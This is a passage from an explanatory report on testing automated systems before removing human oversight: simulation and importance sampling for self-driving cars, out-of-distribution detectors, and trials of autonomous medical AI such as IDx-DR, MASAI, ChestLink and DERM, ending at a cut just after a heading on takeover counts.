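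Testers can stage rare dangerous situations in three settings. In a simulation, the driving software runs in a computer model of the road. It can go through thousands of these situations without harming anyone, but the results are only as reliable as the model. On a test track, a real car uses its own sensors and brakes to respond to mannequins or dummy cars on moving platforms. Each run takes time to set up, and a track has little of the clutter of a real street. Testers can also stage an event on a public road, for example by having a colleague pull out of a driveway in front of the car while a safety driver sits at the wheel. The surroundings are real, but only mild versions of the event are safe.

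Developers often combine these settings. The robotaxi company Waymo records sensor data on a track while people act out a conflict at a safe distance. It then changes their positions or speeds in simulation to make the conflict urgent.

### From catalogue to pass mark

Scenario-based testing begins with a catalogue of situations the car might meet. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo, the researchers' employer, builds one. Engineers list combinations of road user, position, traffic signal and manoeuvre, remove those that cannot lead to a conflict, and compare the rest with crash records and studies of everyday driving. Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its test vehicles recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in the Phoenix suburbs where it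 already operated. The engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

The next step is to choose a range of values for each situation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that cuts in from the next lane. The gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds define each case. The team sorted the cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake, left out the trivial and impossible ones, and sampled the difficult ones most densely.

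Finally, testers need a pass criterion. Liu and colleagues run each case three times and require the car to avoid a collision in every case. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports that Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed in 6 of 14 situations. In 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian.

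The 95% confidence that a pass in this test is supposed to give depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, the team treated this as certain within a set distance of each passed case. But in another test, the same software, Autoware, got stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in a particular position relative to it. A grid of test cases could easily miss a fault like that.

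Waymo compared its software with a model of an attentive human driver in more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. The software had to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and it did. Testing by group comes closer than a single overall score to showing that the software is no worse than the model anywhere. But Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the result is not a crash rate.

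### Importance sampling

To estimate a crash rate, testers have to take account of how often each situation occurs. Importance sampling lets them simulate dangerous situations more often than they really happen and then correct for it, just as a hospital can collect extra children's scans and weight them back to their usual share. The estimated crash rate over n simulated trips is

(1 ÷ n) × the sum of w(x) × I(x), where w(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

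Here P(x) is the probability of trip x in real traffic, q(x) is its probability in the simulation, and I(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a child runs out in front of the car on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car hits the child on 2% of those trips and never crashes otherwise. It therefore crashes twice per million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes. If testers put a running child into half of the trips, 10,000 trips will produce about 100 crashes. To correct for the added children, they weight each crash by 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, which is again two per million. The testers get the same precision with one five-thousandth of the trips.

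The method is right on average as long as the simulation can produce every kind of crash that could really happen. But a single estimate can be badly wrong if the car fails where testers didn't expect. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 100,000 trips without a child, which makes the true rate six times higher. There is a 95% chance that the 5,000 simulated trips without a child would include no such crash, and the estimate would then stay near two per million. If one did occur, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to about 200 per million.

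Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testing therefore has to include a large amount of ordinary driving as well as a search for rare dangers.

### Training the surrounding traffic

Real traffic allows too many manoeuvres for testers to pick out the dangerous ones by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to select them. The cars around the vehicle being tested mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

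Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. This normally fails when the reward depends on a crash, because crashes are so rare that almost none of the training data is informative. They therefore removed the moments when no crash was near, which made up more than 99% of the time steps in one experiment, and joined the rest together.

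On a simulated two-lane highway, about 91,000 tests with this traffic estimated the crash rate as precisely as 190 million ordinary tests, a speed-up of about 2,100. For trips of 25 kilometres, the speed-up was about 940. The largest speed-up, about 100,000, came from two test tracks where a real car running Autoware drove among virtual ones. The estimates reached a 30% margin of error after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million runs on each.

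These figures measure how quickly the method finds the crash rate in simulated traffic, not how realistic that traffic is. Feng and colleagues assumed that a driver's next move depends only on the current positions and speeds of the vehicles, so a driver who has spent ten minutes behind a slow truck behaves like one who has just arrived. They varied the other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather. The method also relies on stand-in models to predict which moves are dangerous before the tested car has faced them. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) averages several such models, which makes the search less dependent on any one of them.

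Liu and colleagues used a related method to estimate how often Autoware would crash on a simulated town course. After about 3,500 laps, they put the rate at three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found the roundabout fault this way, and Autoware's developers fixed it. A result this poor is useful even from an imperfect simulator, because no plausible error in the traffic model could account for so large a gap. An estimate close to the human rate would be useful only if the simulator were much more accurate.

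Newer systems learn more of the simulation from data. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains an opponent whose aggressiveness testers can adjust continuously. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches for whole paths that lead to a crash and penalises those that stray too far from normal driving. Without a limit like this, the search would find crashes that no real driver would cause.

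World models, which are neural networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop, may eventually simulate both human behaviour and what a car's cameras record. Liu and colleagues consider them promising but not yet sufficient. A network trained on ordinary driving has few examples of rare events to learn from, so it largely extrapolates when it simulates them.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Reconstructing past accidents avoids part of this problem because the events really happened. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Of the 107 crashes, 72 had adequate records and involved the kinds of vehicle and road that Waymo's software could handle. An outside engineering firm worked out how the vehicles had moved, without knowing what the reconstructions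 were for. Waymo then ran 91 simulations, replacing one driver in each with its software.

In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and no crash followed. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, avoiding 32 crashes and making four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle still rear-ended the one the software was driving.

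Many drivers in fatal crashes are drunk or distracted, so doing better than them is a low standard. Waymo therefore built a model, called NIEON, of a driver who is sober and always has their eyes on the danger. The first difficulty was measuring response time, because, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out, a real conflict often has no clear starting moment. The model assumes that a driver has an expectation, such as that the car ahead will keep moving, and responds once enough evidence against it has built up. Analysts marked when this evidence began and ended in recorded conflicts where drivers were watching the road. They then fitted a straight line relating response time to the length of that interval.

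Once the model driver responds, its braking reaches a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds, a pattern also based on human data. The simulation runs braking alone and braking with a swerve to either side, then uses the best outcome. Real drivers must choose without knowing which will work, so this makes the standard harder to meet.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that 16 conflicts in the reconstructed crashes required urgent action. The software avoided 12 of those crashes and the model driver avoided 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver. A difference of two crashes is too small to generalise from, and each simulation produced a single outcome with no allowance for errors in the reconstruction.

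The model driver also takes over at the speed and position that Waymo's software has chosen, so the comparison measures only the emergency response. If the software drives into a dangerous position, the model driver starts from there too. In the larger set of scenarios, one new release braked earlier and harder for pedestrians than the previous version, which had passed close by them, but the new release had more simulated collisions. The gap between the software and the model driver hardly changed, because the model driver's evasive action had shifted too.

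A more basic limitation is that a record of human crashes contains only situations in which people failed, so it can't reveal a machine's failures in situations that people handle easily. Another limitation is that the model driver represents a careful and competent human rather than the software and safety driver together.

### Whether the simulator matches the road

Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software. Kusano and colleagues require the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with the real one or further ahead, so that the simulation tends to overstate the danger. But even if the simulation produces enough collisions overall, the simulated car may stop in time in some scenarios where the real one doesn't. If the simulation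 matched the track in all 70 scenarios, and these were a random sample, the upper bound on the simulator's error rate would still be about 4%, or more than 500 of the 13,000 scenarios.

Testers can check a simulation by staging some of its collisions physically, but only those with soft targets, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. High-speed conflicts between vehicles are too dangerous to stage. The staged collisions are therefore not a random sample of the simulated ones, and the check is missing for some of the cases where simulation is most necessary.

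Liu and colleagues gave each simulated human driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjusted those chances until the simulated crashes resembled crash records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan had 3.00. This close match shows that the adjustment worked, but predicting crashes in a city whose records weren't used in the adjustment would be stronger evidence. The researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles instead of making it detect them, so its measured crash rate excludes perception failures.

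Estimates of how often rare events happen are often little better than guesses. If testers have seen an event three times, the 95% interval for its frequency runs from about a fifth of their estimate to nearly three times it. In the example of the running child, the estimated crash rate is proportional to the estimate of how often children run out. More simulation can't reduce the uncertainty in that frequency, so testers should report the crash rate for the whole plausible range of frequencies.

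### Estimating what nobody has listed

A catalogue can't include a condition that nobody has thought of, but the rate at which new types keep appearing gives an estimate of how much is missing. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ types of event have occurred exactly once among n events, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about

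N₁ ÷ n

To see why, we can remove each event from the record in turn and check whether its type appears among the rest. The type will be missing only if it occurred once, so the share of events whose type occurred once is how often an event would have been new relative to the rest of the record.

Suppose test drivers record 10,000 urgent conflicts, and 30 types occur exactly once. About 0.3% of future conflicts will be of types not yet recorded. If another 15 types occurred exactly twice, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about 0.15 percentage points. If a fleet met a million conflicts, about 3,000 of them would be of unrecorded types.

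Kusano and colleagues give real figures for a rough example. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a safety driver had taken over from the software. The catalogue did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, and Waymo then added scenarios for these. The estimate of how much was still missing depends on how many of the new types had occurred only once. If all 106 were different, the estimate is still 25%. If the 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways count as one type and the other 60 were all different, it is 60 ÷ 419, or 14%.

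Testers therefore have to decide how finely to divide the types before they start counting. The estimate also applies only to places and seasons like those in the record, and it doesn't show how dangerous the missing types are or whether the car would handle them. In Waymo's case, safety drivers' interventions exposed the gaps, and testers lose that evidence when the drivers leave.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

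Tests will always miss some conditions, so developers also build detectors that raise an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe three cases such a detector has to notice in software that reads European traffic signs. The software may meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating domain. It may meet a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but may have too few examples in the training images. It may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough images of it. Limiting the car to Europe addresses only the first case.

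Every detector trades missed alarms against false ones. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related problem of predicting imminent danger, and reports that existing methods tend to be too cautious or to overlook critical events. Suppose 100 of every million minutes of driving contain something unfamiliar, and a developer can choose between two detector settings.

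| Per million minutes | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfamiliar minutes that raise an alarm | 90% | 50% |
| Share of familiar minutes that raise an alarm | 1% | 0.01% |
| Missed alarms | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |

A thousand cars that each drive 17 hours a day drive for a combined total of about a million minutes daily. With the sensitive setting, each car would stop needlessly about ten times a day. Stopping at every alarm would reduce overall harm only if continuing in an unfamiliar situation were, on average, more than about 112 times as harmful as stopping. With the strict setting, three times as harmful would be enough, but the car would drive on through half of the unfamiliar situations.

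Measuring how often a detector misses unfamiliar situations raises the original problem again, because the test cases must resemble situations that nobody has thought of. To show that it catches at least 99% of them, testers need about 300 such cases without a miss. Testers can leave some known types of situation out of the training data and check whether the detector flags them, but it may do worse on types that are stranger or more subtle. A detector can limit the harm from gaps in testing, but it can't replace testing, because its own error rates also need to be tested.

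An alarm also helps only if the system can do something safe in response. Software that reads scans can withhold its report, but then a radiologist has to read the scan, so the clinic still needs human fallback for those cases. A car can slow down, pull over or ask a remote assistant for advice. Stopping is usually safe in a quiet street but may not be in a tunnel or on a level crossing. Liu and colleagues mention reports that robotaxis from the company Cruise blocked intersections in San Francisco. Developers therefore have to test the stop itself in the conditions most likely to set off the alarm, including when many cars stop at once.

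## Trials in which the machine decides alone

Tests on stored images and in simulation leave out much of what happens around a real decision, such as a nurse taking a blurred photograph or a patient never coming back. Trials include these events, and a few have tested whether a machine can decide without a person. The best documented of these are in medicine.

### Three designs

The simplest design compares the machine's output with a reference standard, the best available answer for each patient, set by experts who do not see that output. Before the trial starts, the investigators fix the software version and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. The result shows whether the machine meets those minimums, but not whether the doctor it replaces would have done better.

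In a paired comparison, the machine and the doctors judge the same cases. This takes fewer patients than a trial that gives each side different patients, because neither side can get an easier set. At a Stockholm hospital, 55,581 women had their mammograms read in several ways. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The total for comparison was 269, but it included only cancers that at least one reader had flagged, so it left out any that every reader missed.

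A randomised trial randomly assigns patients to one of two ways of working and compares their outcomes. It can detect effects that the other designs miss, such as radiologists reading differently when they know software has already sorted the scans. But it needs far more patients, because each patient experiences only one of the two ways of working.

### What a margin permits

Paired and randomised trials often test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new arrangement is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If two radiologists miss 2 cancers per 1,000 women and the margin is 20%, the new arrangement is allowed to miss up to 2.4 per 1,000, or 40 more per 100,000. It passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its miss rate to the radiologists' lies below 1.2.

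| Missed cancers, new arrangement ÷ old | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.79 to 1.14 | Passes |
| 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 | Fails, because there are too few data |
| 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 | Passes, although it misses more cancers |

As the last row shows, an arrangement can be demonstrably worse than the old one and still be non-inferior, because the margin is the amount of harm the investigators agreed to accept. This harm can also compound. If a service changes its arrangement three times, and each new arrangement misses 20% more cancers than the one before, the last will miss 73% more than the original.

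A trial also has to specify whether its margin is relative or absolute. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms with a margin of 5%. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%. A margin of five percentage points would have allowed the software a sensitivity as low as 38.7%, while a relative margin of 5% would have allowed no lower than 41.5%. The software scored 54.1%, so the choice between the two did not affect the result.

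### Eye screening without a specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first such authorisation in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind it, which the maker funded. An outside firm locked the software and kept the maker away from the results until the end.

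The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those to set the reference standard. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and people already diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy.

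Of 819 patients with usable results, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The software detected 173 of them. Its adjusted sensitivity was 87.2% and its adjusted specificity was 90.7%. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a reference standard that covered more of the retina.

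The paper gives the preset thresholds as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the results exceeded both. But the statistical test only had to rule out values below 75% and 77.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the software catches at least 85% of cases. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a later competitor, AEYE-DS, which had stricter criteria. The lower ends of its intervals had to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. According to records republished by the consultancy Innolitics, AEYE-DS met both criteria with one photograph per eye but missed the specificity criterion with two.

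Seventy-three patients who completed the IDx-DR trial are missing from the main result. The software could not read the images of 33, of whom 10 had the disease. A clinic that refers all such patients to a specialist finds 183 of the 208 people with disease (88%), compared with 83% if it refers none of them. The other 40 had no complete reference grading. Even when Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity was 80.7%, above the 75% minimum.

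Missing results were more common in some groups than in others. About 13% of Black participants had no usable result, compared with 6% of white participants. The paper describes the difference as not significant, but by a simple test, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a thousand trials. Cataracts may explain part of the gap, since they were much more common among patients without results.

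The FDA attached conditions to the authorisation, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The software is for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and works with one model of camera. The maker must train operators and follow a protocol for software changes. Patients who get no result must be retested or referred, and the label warns that the software does not screen for anything else, such as glaucoma. A specialist might notice other diseases during an examination, but in the trial, 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, would have gone home without a referral.

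The FDA accepted the risk of missed disease because the condition usually progresses slowly, so another screening may catch it, and because patients should still see an eye specialist every year. The second safeguard is weak, since Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of examinations. But this low attendance is also the best argument for the authorisation, because many patients would otherwise not have been examined at all. Removing human readers from a programme in which they already read every image would require a stronger case.

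*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, and notes that the maker accepts contractual liability for it. Clinics can easily measure how often the software gives no result. Its accuracy in routine use is much harder to check, because clinics tell patients with a negative result to return in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018) and take no reference photographs in the meantime. In the trial, 25 of the 581 patients the software cleared had the disease, or about 1 in 23. The share should be lower in an ordinary clinic, since the investigators recruited people with high blood sugar to find more disease.

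### MASAI and the second radiologist

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a smaller step, in which at least one radiologist still read every examination. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the AI group, software scored every examination from 1 to 10. Those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had a single reader.

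The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000), a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI arrangement passed narrowly, because the upper limit of 1.18 was just below the 1.20 allowed by the 20% margin.

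MASAI was small for this question. If the two arrangements had been equally good, a trial with this many interval cancers would have had only about a 25% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 270,000 women in each group. MASAI passed because the AI group did better than the control group. EDITH, the British trial of 700,000 women mentioned at the start, is on the larger scale needed and, like MASAI, keeps the first radiologist. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that EDITH will run for three years.

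Other MASAI results were favourable. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Higher detection is ambiguous on its own, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding them also raises measured sensitivity. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, such harmless cancers are unlikely to be the main explanation for the increase, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

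MASAI's results support the whole arrangement, in which software sorts the scans, marks suspicious areas and replaces some second readings. They can't separate the effect of dropping the second radiologist from the effect of helping the first. MASAI did not test dropping the second radiologist without giving the first any marks or scores.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which software classified the examinations of 31,301 women. The software treated about two thirds as low risk and therefore normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This would have cut the radiologists' work by 63.6%. The approach found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading. It also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, which is about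 seven more recalls for each extra cancer found.

The trial used a paired design in which every examination also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, an account by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. This made the trial safe to run, because no woman depended on the software alone. But radiologists still read the scans that the software had cleared, as they ordinarily would, so the trial could not show what happens to their skill or attention when they see only the difficult third that the software does not clear.

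The higher detection rate also combines two effects. AI support may have helped radiologists find more cancers in the riskier scans, while some cancers went unnoticed in the scans that the software cleared. The case for removing people depends on the second effect, which a single detection rate can hide. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored examinations in which clearing about 70% of scans without a radiologist would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a programme that finds 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 17 missed cancers per 100,000 women.

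The Córdoba result also differed by type of scan. On standard digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. On tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, neither figure changed much. A clinic that uses only tomosynthesis would save reading time but probably wouldn't find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the operator controls the reduction in work by choosing the score below which nobody reads the scan.

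### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to clear than screening mammograms because so many of them show an abnormality. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, which reports an X-ray without a radiologist when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists provided the reference answers.

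The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3%. It achieved this by clearing very few images. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 8% of the total workload. It also cleared 10 abnormal images, so about 1 in 13 of the patients it cleared had an abnormality, although only one was critical. Because the study used old images, no patient's care depended on the software, and the study could not show whether doctors would act differently on an automated report.

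### DERM and the second read

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, examines close-up photographs of skin lesions from patients urgently referred by a family doctor for suspected cancer. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the image, as its European certificate allows. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, approved DERM's use for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

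NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that DERM caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas in health services already using it. It also describes a study that compared DERM directly with dermatologists who assessed photographs. DERM caught 94% of cancers (interval about 85% to 98%) and the dermatologists caught 97% (89% to 99.5%). The committee noted that the intervals overlapped and agreed that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. Taken at face value, though, the figures mean that DERM missed twice as many cancers. Neither this study nor a similar one tested for equivalence, and neither the overlapping intervals nor the limited data can settle whether DERM was less sensitive.

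NICE considered an estimate that the second read, in which a dermatologist checks the lesions that DERM would discharge, would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. At two hospital trusts, however, the second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. In a rough calculation for 10,000 lesions, 6% of them cancerous, DERM alone would miss 30 cancers and, with a specificity of 70%, discharge about 6,600 lesions. The second reader would catch 18 of the 30 cancers but overturn between 2,600 and 3,300 discharges, or roughly 150 to 180 for each cancer caught. At the company's price of £17 per review, the reading alone would cost about £6,200 per cancer caught. Many people would think that worth paying, but the second read also takes up much of the capacity that DERM was supposed to free.

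The committee had very little evidence on darker skin. One of the main studies included nobody with black skin, and in another only 1% of participants had black skin. The company's own data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the numbers were small. Fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. NICE had 27,747 lesions from recent use with enough information to calculate sensitivity. If 6% were cancers, at most about eight would have been in Black and Asian patients. Even if DERM caught all eight, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 31%. The committee's clinical experts also wanted studies to measure skin tone with an instrument instead of the usual six-point scale.

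NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) therefore requires a healthcare professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin. For everyone else, this second read is one of several optional safeguards. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read for all patients and to drop it once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". Neither document gives a number of cases or a miss rate that would justify that confidence. Removing human review for some groups and not others is sensible, but there may still be little evidence on darker skin at the end of the three years, even if hospitals keep careful records, because the cancers are rare.

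NICE's committee first recommended more research before any such use. A review panel then found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions, which allows use while data accumulate if there are ways to limit the risk. So the final recommendation reflects both the accuracy figures and a judgement about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

### Finding the disease that the machine missed

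A trial can measure missed disease only if someone eventually finds out whether the patients the machine cleared had the disease. In the IDx-DR trial, nearly everyone received a reference grading. Investigators can't biopsy every woman in a breast screening trial, so they wait for interval cancers to appear. The length of follow-up affects the measured sensitivity. In MASAI, which followed women for two years, double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8%. In the British study of Google's software, which followed them for 39 months, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. The two studies compared different readers, but a longer follow-up also counts more late cancers as missed, including some that no reader could have seen at the time.

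Checking a random sample of cleared patients is quicker, but the sample has to be large. If software clears 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms and radiologists find no cancer in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the share with cancer is 1%. As many as 60 cancers could then have been missed, about the number that double reading normally finds in all 10,000 women. Checking all 6,000 would remove the sampling error, but it would find only the cancers that radiologists can see and would use up the reading time that the software had saved.

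Even complete follow-up can miss very rare harms. If a particular kind of serious failure never occurred among the about 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group, it could still affect up to 1 woman in 18,000. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*), so that rate would mean almost 120 failures a year. In small groups, such as DERM's eight cancers, even much more common failures can go undetected.

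### When the software changes

A trial's results apply to the version it tested, and products often change before a trial is finished. MASAI recruited its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. IDx-DR has had several updates since its trial. Regulators cleared one in 2021 based on usability tests, with no new clinical data. For the next update, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1% in a test on images from the original trial.

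Reusing the old images is inexpensive and would reveal a serious loss of accuracy. But each reuse makes the test a little less independent, because developers may come to prefer versions that happen to do well on those images. Stored images also can't show whether staff would take equally good photographs with new equipment. When the maker moved to a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. It seems reasonable to require a new trial whenever the camera, the patients or the staff's task changes. If only the software changes, old images may be enough, provided that the company keeps some of them from its developers.

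### Whether to require a randomised trial

The argument for requiring at least a randomised trial is that removing a person changes more than the accuracy of one decision. The remaining radiologists see a different mix of scans. Patients who learn that no doctor looked at their results may go back to their family doctor, as lay members of NICE's committee feared. Only a comparison of the whole system with and without the person measures all these effects, and randomisation prevents hospitals from sending the easier patients to the machine.

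However, randomised trials are slow, and most are too small to detect the harms that matter most. A strict rule requiring them would also have blocked nearly all of the 1,357 American AI devices mentioned earlier, since only 34 had any registered trial. A paired study is more efficient for the narrow question of which cases the machine gets wrong. It shows which cancers the doctors would have found and the machine would have missed, and every patient still gets a human reading while it runs. DERM needed a paired study, with a margin fixed in advance and enough cancers to test it, more than it needed a randomised trial.

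A better minimum is a study in the setting where the machine will work, with locked software, a preset margin, and follow-up of the people it clears. Where the person already reads every case, the study should be paired. Randomisation should also be required when removing the person is likely to change how staff or patients behave, or when early detection may not improve health. Breast screening meets both conditions. A screening programme could run the paired study first and, if the software passes, randomise women between the old arrangement and the new one, stopping early if interval cancers rise.

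## Supervised running: evidence gathered while the human is still there

An organisation that already runs an automated system with human fallback collects evidence from its own cases every day at little extra cost, whereas trials are expensive and temporary. But supervised running measures how well the system and the person perform together, and the decision to remove the person depends on how often the system fails alone.

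Suppose 10,000 supervised cases end with two harmful errors, and the reviewer never overrides a correct output. The machine made four errors if the reviewer catches half of them, and 40 if the reviewer catches 95%. Removing the reviewer would therefore double the harm or multiply it by 20, but the supervised record would be the same either way. Adding the reviewer's justified corrections to the errors that got through would give the machine's total, but someone would have to check which corrections were justified and find the errors nobody noticed. Checking is harder in driving, because once a safety driver takes the wheel, nobody sees what the car would have done.

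### Measuring the machine on its own

In shadow mode, the machine logs its output for every case while the person works as before, without seeing it. Hospitals around Boston tested the sepsis model this way. The operator later compares the machine's outputs and the person's decisions with the right answers to find the errors each made and how much those errors overlap.

This works best when each case ends in a single answer, such as a report on a scan. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain the limit in *READY or Not*, a method for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs. Testers can replay saved runs under any review rule if a person only accepts or rejects finished work, but they have to run the system again or simulate the rest if the person's intervention changes what happens next. In driving, almost every intervention does. If a car in shadow mode would have braked two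 seconds before the human driver did, the rest of its plan applies to a situation that never arose. The problem is milder in medicine, but if a doctor refuses a prescription that the software would have approved, the patient doesn't take the drug, and nobody learns whether it would have done harm.

For driving, engineers can replay each takeover by loading the recorded scene into a simulator, removing the safety driver's action and letting the software carry on. Waymo's simulated collisions, which exposed gaps in its catalogue of scenarios, came from replayed takeovers. As a hypothetical example, a fleet drives a million supervised miles with 500 takeovers and one collision that the safety driver failed to prevent. If replay shows that 12 of the takeovers prevented a collision, the software alone would have had about 13 collisions, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 22. This estimate relies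 on the simulator having correctly classed the other 488 takeovers as harmless, which depends on how well it models the reactions of pedestrians and other drivers. If it is wrong about only 2% of them, the true total is about 23.

When the right answer eventually becomes known, the operator can judge cases by outcome instead of by whether the reviewer agreed with the machine. Agreement is quicker to measure, but a mistake they share counts as a success, and a mistake only the reviewer makes counts against the machine. Measuring agreement can also make a useless machine look good when most cases have the same answer. If doctors approve 95% of requests, a program that approves everything will agree with them 95% of the time.

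### Why counts of takeovers mislead

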